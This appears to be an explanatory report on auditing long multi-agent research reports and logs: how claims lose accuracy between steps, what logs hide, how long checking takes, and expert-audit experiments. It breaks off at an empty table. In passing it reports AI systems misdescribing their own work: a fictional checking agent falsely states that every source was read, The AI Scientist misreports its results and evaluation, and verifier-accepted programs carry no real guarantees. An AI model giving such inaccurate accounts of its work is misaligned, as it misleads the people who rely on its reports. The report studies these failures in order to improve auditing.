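# Auditing long reports and logs from multi-agent language-model pipelines

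## What a multi-agent research pipeline leaves behind for a reviewer

A deep research report is a long, cited text that language models produce by searching for sources, reading them and writing up what they found. OpenAI's guide to an earlier generation of deep research models lists legal and scientific research, market analysis and reporting on a company's internal data as typical uses. A run takes tens of minutes and can draw on hundreds of sources. More recent systems divide the job among several models working in parallel. Auditing such a report means checking its statements, and how the models arrived at them, against the sources and any records the run left behind.

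An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as search or code. In a team of agents, the orchestrator delegates parts of the work to sub-agents. The pipeline is the arrangement of agents and steps that turns a question into a finished report. The report consists largely of claims, which are statements that a reader can check. Each claim is usually one sentence long, and a report sometimes contains several hundred. Each agent also leaves a transcript, the record of its inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs. The log is all the transcripts and other records of one run.

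Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, sort the contents of a log into three groups. Inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts: the task, the list of tools, and standing instructions from the developer or the model's provider. Execution is the loop that follows, in which the model writes reasoning, calls a tool, and gets a result or an error message. The loop can repeat anywhere from a few times to thousands of times. Outputs are the final text and, if someone has scored it, the grade and the grader's instructions. A long run can produce millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

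Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) find in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that most pipelines plan, execute and then synthesise. A planning agent breaks the goal into sub-tasks, other agents carry these out with tools, and a synthesis step merges their notes into one text. Many systems add a reviewing agent at the end. The research system that Anthropic described in 2025 had roughly this structure, with a lead agent, search agents running in parallel and, as The Decoder reported, a separate agent for citations. In OpenAI's current multi-agent service, sub-agents can create their own sub-agents, with no fixed limit on the number of levels.

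### One question on its way through the pipeline

Suppose that a transport department asks whether cutting the speed limit on residential streets from 50 to 30 km/h reduces injuries to pedestrians. (The department, the town of Lindhaven and all the figures about it are fictitious.)

The log opens with the prompt, which may differ from what the department typed. According to OpenAI's guide, in ChatGPT's deep research mode an intermediate model asks the user clarifying questions, then rewrites the request as a longer prompt for the research model. The orchestrator then plans for one sub-agent to look for evaluations of towns that changed their limit, another for national casualty statistics, and a third for criticism of the existing studies.

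Each delegation leaves an entry, but how much of it a customer can read depends on the product. OpenAI's multi-agent beta, which runs on GPT-6.2 and some earlier models, returns an item for every sub-agent that an agent creates and every message between agents, with the names of the author and recipient. The text of the messages is encrypted, so the department could establish that the orchestrator gave a task to a sub-agent called `/root/researcher` but could not read the task. In OpenAI's hosted agent sessions, the live event stream may also omit what agents write to each other, but the customer can retrieve each sub-agent's saved history afterwards. Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions* describes a platform where every agent has its own thread and the coordinator reports in a primary one, so a reviewer who reads only the primary thread is reading the coordinator's account of the other agents'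 work.

If the orchestrator's reasons for splitting the question this way are recorded anywhere, they are in its written reasoning, the text a model produces for itself before it acts. Customers see little of this text. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, the readable version is a summary by a different model, no setting returns the original, and on current models even the summary is hidden unless the developer requests it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the full reasoning travels with the transcript in encrypted form, so nobody who inspects the transcript can read it. OpenAI's multi-agent beta does not support reasoning summaries. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* promises customers that they can trace "which agent did what, in what order, and why". The actions and their order are recorded, but according to Anthropic's own documentation,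 customers can read the reasons only in another model's summary.

Tool calls are more reliable evidence. In OpenAI's format, the output of a deep research run lists each search and each page the model opened. In the example, the first sub-agent searches for evaluations and opens a newspaper article about one from Lindhaven. The journalist writes that pedestrian injuries there fell by 24% over three years on the streets with the new limit. Several paragraphs later, the journalist adds that injuries fell by 15% on comparable streets that kept the old limit. The sub-agent writes a note: "Lindhaven evaluation (2021): pedestrian injuries down 24% under 30 km/h limit."

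The note omits the comparison streets, and nothing in the log shows the omission. Notes are short by design. A sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000, according to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes on the company's engineering guides. The transcript still contains the article, so a reviewer can find the 15% in the tool result. But tool results can also be incomplete. If the sub-agent had run a command to extract text from a long file, the record might not show whether the output was cut short, because OpenAI's *Observability and usage* warns that the customer's interface does not indicate when this happens.

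After dozens of pages, the sub-agent nears the limit of its context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. According to Anthropic's guide to the problem, an agent in a loop keeps generating material that might matter for its next step, so some of the text must be removed. The usual remedy is context compaction, which replaces an agent's earlier history with a shorter summary so that it can go on working. In the version that Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes, the model writes the summary, and the developer can keep the most recent turns word for word. Developers can also supply their own instructions for the summary, in case the default summary omits something that a later turn needs.

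*Compaction*, a page from the UK AI Security Institute about its evaluation software, lists blunter methods, such as deleting tool results and reasoning from the history or keeping only a percentage of it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a similar way to clear old tool results. Whichever method the pipeline uses, the Lindhaven article is removed from the history while the note remains, so the sub-agent can no longer correct the note without opening the article again.

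Compaction shortens the context an agent works from, but what a reviewer can read depends on what the developer saved. If the developer archived the full transcript, the reviewer has more text than the agent had when it wrote its conclusions, and must work out which parts the agent could still see. The reviewer can also have less than the agent had, as can happen with OpenAI's compaction, which produces an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". According to OpenAI's documentation, developers may drop everything before that item to keep later requests small, but a developer who does so without saving a copy loses the readable version. In OpenAI's multi-agent beta, compaction is on by default for the root agent and for each sub-agent separately.

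Next, a writing agent merges the notes of all three sub-agents. From the Lindhaven note, it writes: "Lowering the limit to 30 km/h cut pedestrian injuries in Lindhaven by about a quarter." It links this sentence to the town's evaluation, which the note names. No agent has opened the evaluation, but a reviewer can't tell that from the citation record. In the example in OpenAI's *Deep research*, such a record contains a web address, a page title and two numbers that mark where the cited passage of the report begins and ends. The reader still has to find the relevant passage on the linked page. If a separate agent adds the citations after the findings are in, as in Anthropic's 2025 system, the cited page may not be the one the writer used.

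The log also records the least about the synthesis step. "Down 24% under" has become "cut by about a quarter", which is a causal claim, and no tool call corresponds to that change. Rasheed and colleagues describe a real case in which The AI Scientist, an automated research system from 2024, reported improved training efficiency for a method that had used 23% more computation and 18% more time. The logs contained the code and the measurements but didn't show how the system got from those measurements to that description, so independent evaluators had to reconstruct it by hand.

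Finally, a checking agent compares the draft's "about a quarter" with the 24% in the note, accepts it, and moves the sentence up into the summary. It also adds a statement on method that the agents read every cited evaluation in full. Rasheed and colleagues observe that reviewing agents often work from the same evidence as the writer, so they test whether a draft is consistent with itself and miss errors introduced earlier in the pipeline.

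### Four questions about one sentence

The provenance of a claim is its sources and the steps that produced it. Traceability is how well a reviewer can follow the claim back to its provenance. Support is a narrower relation between two texts. A source supports a claim when a reader can find in the source what the claim attributes to it. These terms help separate four questions that people often confuse when they ask whether a report "checks out".

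| Question | Answer for the Lindhaven sentence | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited source exist? | Yes. The link opens the town's 2021 evaluation. | The link |
| Does the source support the sentence? | No. The evaluation reports falls of 24% and 15%, and credits the limit with the difference at most. | The relevant passage |
| Is the sentence true? | Yes, by luck. A later study of hospital records, which no agent opened, found injuries that the police had missed and put the effect of the limit at about a quarter. | Evidence from outside the report |
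| Did the pipeline reach it in the way it reports? | No. The agents read a newspaper article and never opened the evaluation. | The log |

If a report accurately repeats a source that is wrong, its claim is supported but false. An invented reference can't support the sentence that cites it, but the sentence may still be true, for example because it is common knowledge.

The history of a true claim helps a reviewer judge the rest of the report, even though it hardly matters for the claim itself. A reviewer who has checked ten claims wants to infer something about the other three hundred, and a claim that came out true by luck is no evidence that the others are true. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point about tests of coding agents. An agent that fixes a bug may have understood the problem or copied the fix from the project's own version history, and the final result looks the same either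 way.

### Running it again and tracing it back

Rasheed and colleagues consider standard record-keeping for computational research, including general formats such as W3C PROV, better suited to reproducing a run than to tracing a claim. Reproducing a run means executing the pipeline again to see whether it gives the same result, while tracing a claim means following one sentence of an existing report back to its sources.

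A second run of a language-model pipeline is weak evidence about the first. The models may open different pages and write a different sentence about Lindhaven, or none, or they may repeat the mistake exactly. Either way, the department learns little about why the sentence is in its report. A reviewer with the log could find the newspaper article without running anything.

The public often doesn't get the materials needed to reproduce a run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems, most of them for computational work. The developers of 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance decisions) or execution traces that reproduction requires. The gap is wide, though the sample is small and includes a few systems from neighbouring fields such as chemistry.

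### Who audits, and for what

A scientist who wants to build on a report mostly needs to know whether the few sentences she will use are supported and true, and she usually doesn't need the log for that. The transport department, as a client, may act on the whole report, so it needs a rough idea of how many of the claims are bad, and it may have only the finished text to work from.

Evaluators of AI systems care about the process because they want to know whether a good score reflects an ability that will carry over to real use. An incident investigator may have no report to check, only the log and the damage, and has to establish what the agents did. The evidence needed depends on the purpose. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a few confirmed cases are enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, and that the search should above all avoid missing any. The transport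 department needs a representative sample, because it could not learn much about its error rate from a few confirmed errors.

The reviewer may also be a judge model, a language model used to label or grade another model's output or log. To test either kind of reviewer, experimenters can hide known-answer claims, whose correct labels they know in advance, among the rest. They also need the false-positive rate, the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags. In a report with 380 sound claims, a 5% rate means 19 false alarms that somebody has to investigate.

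The rest of this report reviews evidence on how well the four questions can be answered in practice. It starts with how much effort checking takes, experiments on experts, citation benchmarks, and published errors that human reviewers let through. It then covers sampling, claim tracing, and the use of people and judge models to answer questions about logs. It also describes a large 2026 investigation of agents' logs in which reviewers had to use these methods on a real case.

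## Why checking a long report can cost more than producing it

A pipeline that writes a report with 300 claims in 30 minutes spends an average of six seconds on each claim. A reviewer needs longer than that to open a link and find the right paragraph, so checking the whole report will almost always take longer than producing it. A human analyst, by contrast, might need a month or more to write the same report, and a reviewer could probably check it in less time.

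### Hours of reading, hours of checking

The most thorough reviewer would read the entire log. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. A common rule of thumb puts a token at about 0.75 English words. A log of 13 million tokens, the size of one run that Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe in *Transect*, would then hold about 9.75 million words:

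9,750,000 words ÷ 238 words a minute ≈ 41,000 minutes ≈ 680 hours

Reading the full log would take about 680 hours, or 17 weeks of full-time work. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the time could range from about 540 to 930 hours. The estimate assumes 0.75 words per token, which suits ordinary prose. Logs also contain code, web addresses and error messages, which have fewer words per token but which people read more slowly than prose, so the 680 hours is rough. A log a tenth as long would still take 68 hours.

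Carver, a reading researcher whom Brysbaert discusses, put the speed of scanning a text for particular words at 650 words a minute. At that speed, skimming the log would still take 250 hours, and the reviewer would not understand it. She could instead read only what the lead agent wrote, about 11% of the tokens in that run, in roughly 75 hours. In the Lindhaven example, she would then miss the newspaper article, because only a sub-agent opened it.

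Most reviewers would start from the report and check its claims. If each claim takes 20 minutes, 300 claims take 100 hours. The 20 minutes is also an assumption, and the total would be 25 hours at five minutes a claim or 300 hours at an hour a claim. A reviewer who reads at Brysbaert's average speed needs 34 minutes for one 8,000-word study, so to check a claim in 20 minutes she has to find the relevant passage without reading the whole study.

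Reading the report takes very little time compared with checking it. At 25 words per claim, the 300 claims come to 7,500 words, or half an hour of reading. Rasheed and colleagues attribute most of the effort to tracing, which means working out which passage supports which sentence, what the agents ignored, and where the evidence conflicts. Finding what the agents ignored probably takes the most work, because it doesn't appear in the cited passage.

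An organisation can run ten pipelines at once and have ten reports within half an hour, but the reports would need 1,000 hours of checking. Pilditch and colleagues point out that reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to the volume of transcripts.

### How errors accumulate between steps

A simple model shows why a reviewer might expect a fair number of bad claims even from a careful pipeline. Suppose a claim passes through *k* steps, and each step independently keeps it intact with probability *p*. The claim then survives all the steps with probability *p*^*k*.

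In the Lindhaven example the claim passes from the article into a note, through compaction, into the draft, past the checking agent and into the summary, which makes five steps. With *p* = 0.97, the claim survives with probability 0.97^5, or about 86%. In a report with 300 claims, about 42 would arrive damaged, although every step was 97% reliable. Small changes in *p* matter a great deal when the chain is long:

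| Reliability of each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 97% | 91% | 86% | 74% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

The independence assumption is unrealistic partly because some claims are more fragile than others. A date is easy to copy, while a finding that depends on a comparison group is easy to garble, and the same kind of claim may go wrong at one step after another. Suppose that 270 of the 300 claims are never damaged, and that each of the other 30 survives each step with probability 0.7. The first step still keeps 97% of all claims intact. But after five steps, only about 25 claims are damaged, all of them fragile, instead of the 42 expected if every claim had the same 97% chance of surviving each step. A reviewer who could recognise the fragile kind would know which claims to check.

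Errors can also occur in groups. If ten sentences rely on one sub-agent's note, a mistake in the note affects all ten. This grouping doesn't change the expected number of affected claims, but some reports will have very few and others a great many.

An early mistake also affects what an agent later searches for, runs and writes, as Rasheed and colleagues note. If the orchestrator takes "residential streets" to mean all urban roads, the result will answer the wrong question even if the sub-agents report their sources perfectly. *p*^*k* doesn't capture this kind of error, because every claim reaches the report intact. Such errors may be common. Rasheed and colleagues cite an analysis of multi-agent systems that traced 44.2% of failures to faulty specifications, misread tasks and poor division of the work.

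The formula has no term for repairs either. A checking agent that reopened the newspaper article could restore the missing 15%.

### Claims with no single passage behind them

The estimate of 20 minutes per claim assumes that a single passage supports the claim. Suppose the transport department's report also states that most towns that lowered the limit saw injuries fall, and that no evaluation found a rise. If the agents read seven evaluations, no single one can show what happened in most towns, so the reviewer has to find the result in each. At 20 minutes per evaluation, that takes two hours and 20 minutes.

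The second half of the sentence is harder to check, because no source can show that no other source disagrees. The reviewer can confirm that none of the seven evaluations found a rise. To judge whether some other evaluation did, she needs to know which search terms the sub-agents used and which results they didn't open, and she may have to search again herself. Synthesis produces many such claims, because readers want the overall picture more than a list of each source's findings.

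The evidence for a single sentence in a report can be scattered across the log. Pilditch and colleagues list the ability to connect distant events in a transcript among the scarce skills that reviewing demands. Rasheed and colleagues give an example from The AI Scientist. Its plan called for cross-validation (testing a model on data held back from training) with several different settings, but later revisions of the code effectively tested only one. The final manuscript still described the broader evaluation. Because the manuscript matches the plan and the code ran without errors, a reviewer has to compare the plan, the revised code and the manuscript to find the error.

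Running the pipeline again doesn't spare the reviewer this work, because a second run is weak evidence about the first. A developer could use many runs to estimate how often the pipeline makes a certain kind of mistake, but the reviewer can't use them to determine whether the department's report contains that mistake. Each run also produces another log to read.

### When an explanation saves the reviewer work

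Research on explanations from AI systems gives some reason to doubt developers' frequent claim that a log solves these problems by explaining how the report was produced. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviewed studies in which a system recommends an answer, sometimes with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. Explanations rarely helped the person and system together do better than either alone, and in several studies they made people trust the system more even when it was wrong.

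Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. A person given only the answer that there is a way through must either believe it or solve the maze herself, but if the system draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. They compare this to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick.

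Verification can make even an unreliable system useful. In an example by Fok and Weld, a person who is right 80% of the time works with a system that is right 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the system is right, she accepts those answers and solves the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Fok and Weld's table of earlier studies fits the theory closely. In all five entries where the explanation allowed verification, the person and system together outperformed either one alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 entries, and in those three, people working with the system also achieved this when they saw only its recommendation and a confidence score. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already known, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

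They also restrict the argument to single decisions and suggest that explanations may be more useful in audits. This exception matters to an incident investigator, who needs a faithful record of the agents' actions even if it is slow to read. The transport department, however, wants to know whether a source supports a sentence, and a complete log makes that harder to check because it includes all the work that led nowhere.

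Putting a quotation from the source beside each claim comes closer to drawing the path. If it cut the time per claim from 20 minutes to two, the department could check 300 claims in 10 hours. But a quotation helps only with some claims. Fok and Weld consider a maze with three exits, where the system names the nearest exit and draws the path to it. They conjecture that this would not help, because the person would still have to work out the distance to the other two. A claim that 30 km/h limits prevent more injuries than speed cameras also requires a comparison, and a quotation about speed limits supports only one side of it. A quotation can also omit context needed to judge the claim. In the Lindhaven article, the quotation "fell by 24%" would be accurate, but it would leave out the fall on the comparison streets, which appears several paragraphs away.

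### Proofs that a machine can check

Some argue that checking is usually the easy part, and they are certainly right about formal proofs. In formal verification, someone writes a specification, which states precisely what a program must do, and then proves that the program meets it. A proof checker such as Rocq or Lean accepts the proof only if every step is valid. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates nonsense, since the checker will reject the invalid proof and force the model to try again. The *p*^*k* model is a poor guide here because an unreliable team of agents needs more attempts, but its errors don't build up in a proof that the checker accepts.

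Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and a partner, Theorem, used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. They started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic turned the outcome that each test expects into a formal property, Claude wrote the proof, and Rocq checked it. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines. At five words a line, a person would need more than 60,000 hours to read them, but nobody has to because Rocq does the checking.

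Someone still has to read what the proofs establish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 entry points into the libraries, the test program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs apply to a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running in a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. They do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. For example, an image library that turned every photograph into a grey rectangle could satisfy this property, unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the picture.

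The reviewer's task is still far smaller than reading the proofs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from a Google DeepMind team, reports security proofs for the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The team's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that a reviewer must examine or take on trust. That is about one line for every 250 lines of proof, although those lines are presumably demanding to review. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification and modelling. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with that work, but independent evidence also supports their argument.

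kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes an overnight attempt to break a compression library that its developers had verified in Lean. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not realize the code was verified and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers in parallel. According to the results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), the verified code produced no memory errors in 105 million executions. Claude found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assume to be correct.

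In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) showed that a checker's approval can mean little. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they reproduced a published pipeline in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts at simple programming tasks. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% contained no guarantees about their results, and only 1.9% contained a guarantee that referred to the separate specification. The pipeline's prompt included no instruction to write such guarantees, and Vempaty and colleagues blame the use of acceptance as a measure, not the pipeline. They also warn that a guarantee can be meaningful without referring to the specification, so 1.9% is not the share of worthwhile proofs.

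A program that refers to its specification can still be wrong, because the specification may be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues describe a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification accepts any number that is zero or greater. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program returns 0, and the proof still succeeds. In their pipeline, every accepted program referred to its specification, yet 11% failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 15% on another. They treat these failures as a rough indicator of weak specifications, since there may be other causes.

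No tool can verify a research report the way Rocq verifies a proof. Ding and colleagues rank the signals for verifying a research system's output, with formal verifiers at the top and human judgement in the bottom band, next to a model's opinion of its own work. Most claims about speed limits have to be checked with signals from that bottom band. A program can confirm that a quotation appears word for word in the saved source and can recompute a percentage, but a person or a judge model still has to decide whether the quoted words justify the sentence. This is the same problem as deciding whether a specification matches what its author meant, except that a reviewer has to decide it for every claim in a report and only once for each specification in a proof.

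### What only measurement can settle

Most of the figures above depend on assumptions about how people and pipelines behave, which can't be worked out from first principles. An expert who needs two minutes per claim would check 300 claims in 10 hours, while one who needs an hour per claim would take 300 hours. Over five steps, a pipeline with *p* = 0.99 would damage about 15 of the 300 claims, and one with *p* = 0.9 would damage about 123.

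The arithmetic also assumes that every check is correct. Suppose that 42 of the 300 claims are bad, and that the reviewer misses a third of them and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. In 100 hours, she finds 28 bad claims, raises about 13 false alarms and leaves 14 errors in the report. If she misses two thirds of the bad claims, she spends the same 100 hours and leaves 28 errors.

Researchers can time experts and test them on claims whose answers are already known. Measuring *p* is harder, because somebody has to trace a sample of claims through a log and decide at every step whether each claim is still intact.

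## Experiments on how well experts verify claims in long reports

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to check deep research reports in their own fields and hid claims with known answers among the rest. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. When they ruled on disputes raised by a fact-checking agent, the figure rose to 90.9% over three rounds. Both numbers are easy to misread because most of the hidden claims were false and the agents were fairly accurate on their own.

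### Specialists checking reports on their own questions

The team, from Duke University, Amazon and Boston University, recruited PhD students with first-author publications in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. It chose current students because more senior researchers in a pilot had often been less attuned to fine details. Each specialist wrote six research questions about subjects they knew from their own work. Three deep research systems (OpenAI's, Google's and an open-source one) each produced two reports for each specialist, who picked the three they felt most confident checking, one per system. The main test set contains 15 reports, which suggests that only five people took part.

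The team drew about 40 claims from each report, favouring those that were central to the argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. The specialist had to decide whether the published literature supported each sentence, contradicted it or was inconclusive. A sentence failed if any part of it was faulty. For example, a sentence about how developers had tested a research agent was right about the datasets and the grading, but it counted as contradicted because it wrongly described one dataset as requiring several steps of reasoning.

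The label "supported" here is broader than support as defined earlier, because evidence from outside the report also counts. The hospital study alone could be enough to label the Lindhaven sentence "supported".

The specialists had good reason to try hard. They earned about $30 an hour on average, knew that the batches contained hidden tests, and had to pass those tests to receive full pay.

### How to plant a claim with a known answer

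Known-answer claims made up about a quarter of the items. Huang and colleagues made the false ones by editing real sentences from the reports, using a list of errors they had seen deep research systems make in gathering, interpreting and generalising from evidence. One edit swapped the credit for two studies' findings on antibiotic resistance in soil. Another changed the share of soil bacteria with a resistance gene from one in 1,000 to one in 300. A third changed persistence from one of the factors associated with better listening scores in a study to the primary factor.

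Planting errors takes much less work than finding them, because the experimenter only has to confirm that the edit introduced a mistake. That requires far less expertise than judging an untouched claim. For the true items, the team chose sentences that had an explicit citation and made a narrow claim, such as a single statistic. A language model and then a person compared each sentence with its source.

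About a month after the last round, the specialists saw the hidden claims again, this time with an explanation of how the team had made them, and agreed with 99.3% of the intended labels. A faulty answer key is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores, although people who are shown an edit tend to accept that it is a mistake.

It is hard to tell whether planted errors resemble natural ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The other seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Litvak says nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

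The DeepFact list includes omissions, such as ignored counter-evidence and dropped qualifiers, but editing one sentence can hardly reproduce the gap left when agents never looked for the evidence. An edit can also leave traces. In two of the three examples Huang and colleagues print, the original sentence has a link and the altered one does not, which could make the error harder to check or easier to spot.

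Planted flaws can be much harder to find when nobody points to the sentence containing them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. Those reviewers had to judge a whole paper, while the DeepFact specialists checked a list of selected claims.

### What the 60.8% measures

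The test set contains 143 claims with known answers, of which 120 are altered and 23 are sound. The specialists judged 87 of them correctly, an accuracy of 60.8%. Because most of the claims are altered, this score depends mostly on how many altered claims the specialists caught. Labelling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, but the specialists didn't know the mix, and those labels wouldn't have helped the transport department, which needs to know which claims it can rely on.

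The single accuracy figure still limits how many altered claims the specialists could have caught. If they accepted all 23 sound claims, they caught 64 of the 120 altered ones. If they wrongly rejected all 23, they caught 87. So they missed between 28% and 47% of the altered claims. At that rate, a reviewer of the earlier example report, which had 42 bad claims, would miss between 12 and 20 of them.

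The accuracy doesn't carry over to ordinary reports, where false claims are less common. Among the unaltered test claims, 27.0% were unsupported, and even that share is probably too high for a whole report because the team favoured doubtful claims. If 27.0% of claims were unsupported, a specialist who accepted every sound claim and caught 53% of the bad ones would be right 87% of the time but miss nearly half of the errors.

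The specialists' confidence was a poor guide to their performance. Huang and colleagues note that the specialists reported high confidence in the round where they scored 60.8%.

### Letting an agent dispute the label

The team then tried a procedure it calls Audit-then-Score:

1. The specialists label every claim alone. Their labels and reasons form the first version of the benchmark.
2. An agent checks the same claims. Wherever its verdict differs from the current label, it submits a proposed label with its evidence.
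3. The specialist compares the agent's case with the reasons already on file, and accepts the change only if the agent's case is stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and only then does the team score the agent against it.

The team ran steps 2 to 4 three times, with a stronger agent each time. The specialists did not know how good the agents were. The instructions warned the specialists that both their own labels and the agents' labels contained errors.

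| Round | Agent | Agent alone | Specialists' labels | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 72.7% | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The specialists' accuracy is always on the 143 known-answer claims. So is the agent's 72.7% in round 1, which follows from the published breakdown of decisions, but the other two agent figures are for all 621 test claims. The breakdown for round 1 shows where the improvement came from:

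| Specialist at first | Agent | Specialist after the audit | Share of known-answer claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

On 63 of the 143 claims, either the specialists or the audit was right and the other was wrong. The specialists were right on 23 of these before the audit and 51 after it. They accepted 32 of the 40 valid challenges and rejected 19 of the 23 invalid ones. They would have been right on only 40 if they had accepted every challenge, so they were clearly exercising judgement.

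On 16 claims, the agent made the same error as the current label, and no specialist corrected it. Specialists have little occasion to correct such errors, because the procedure raises no dispute when the agent agrees with the label. The error stays in the benchmark until a later agent disagrees with the label.

Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* attributes the improvement to the difference between the two tasks. An expert starting from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgement, whereas an auditor can concentrate on comparing two concrete cases.

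### Do experts audit better than they label?

Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are better auditors than one-shot labellers. An alternative explanation is that the specialists grew more suspicious. Because 84% of the known-answer claims were altered, anyone who rejected more claims across the board would score higher without judging any better. That could account for part of the rise to 80.4%, but not for the final score. The specialists got 130 of 143 claims right, so they must have accepted at least 10 of the 23 sound claims and caught at least 107 of the 120 altered ones.

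Repetition is harder to rule out. The specialists saw the same claims in up to four rounds, and people who reread a difficult sentence may notice something they missed, with or without an agent. The study had no control group that reread the claims without an agent, and it didn't use new claims in each round. Either would have separated the effect of repetition from the effect of the agent.

The gain is also smaller when aided specialists are compared with the agent instead of with unaided specialists. In round 1 the specialists' labels improved by almost 20 points but ended up only about 8 points above the agent's own 72.7%. In the later rounds the margins over the agent were about 2 and 4 points, though these figures are rough because the two accuracies come from different sets of claims. Adding a specialist to the strongest agent would therefore improve accuracy much less than the rise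 from 60.8% to 90.9% suggests.

Agents can also audit each other. When Huang and colleagues had each agent rule on another's verdicts, the resulting verdicts on claims with known answers were always more accurate than the audited agent's own. It made little difference whether the stronger or the weaker agent did the auditing, which they interpret as a sign that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill does. If so, much of the improvement comes from comparing two independent searches, and an expert is one of several possible judges.

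The experiment gives good evidence that specialists can tell a strong challenge from a weak one, and that specialist and agent together beat either alone in round 1. It gives weaker evidence that auditing brings out an ability that labelling does not. Resampling the 15 reports put the gain from round 2 to round 3 at 4.9 points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 7.9, but it can't make up for having so few specialists.

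### What the checking cost

The whole benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours. It contains 944 claims, including the 621 test claims and 323 from computer science reports that the team's own annotators checked. That comes to about 25 minutes per claim over all rounds, or nearly $13 at $30 an hour. The time is not far from the 20 minutes assumed in the previous section.

The specialists ruled on disputes faster than they labelled claims from scratch. Based on each round's share of expert time divided by its number of claims, a dispute took about 55% as long as a first label in round 1, and about 30% as long in rounds 2 and 3. If a first label took 17 minutes, a dispute in those later rounds would have taken about five. Some of that speed must have come from the specialists already knowing the reports and much of the evidence.

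To test the effect of settling fewer disputes, Huang and colleagues replayed the recorded decisions, applying the specialists' rulings to only a random share of the disputes in each round and leaving the other labels unchanged. With a quarter of disputes audited, accuracy reached 66.4% after round 1 and 76.2% after round 3. With half audited, it ended at 85.3%, the same as after two rounds of auditing every dispute. With three quarters audited, it ended at 89.5%, close to the 90.9% from auditing everything. The replay assumes that specialists with a lighter workload would have made the same rulings.

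The team also tried a stricter rule that changed a label only if an agent auditor agreed with the human auditor. Accuracy rose by about two points in round 2 and fell by slightly less than one point in round 3, so the rule blocked some good corrections along with the bad ones.

### The checking agent on its own

DeepFact-Eval, the agent used in the last two rounds, reads the whole report to work out what a claim means in context. It then writes search queries, summarises the documents it finds, and asks follow-up questions about details the summaries may have omitted. If the evidence still seems insufficient, it searches once more before giving a verdict with reasons.

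Older fact-checking systems split a sentence into small facts and look for a matching snippet in search results. The best of them scored 58.5% on the test set, slightly below the score of about 60% from labelling every claim supported. They often labelled a claim unsupported because the search had found nothing, which works badly for a report when the evidence for a sentence is spread across a document.

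| Checker (all with GPT-4.1) | Accuracy | Cost per claim | Cost for 300 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
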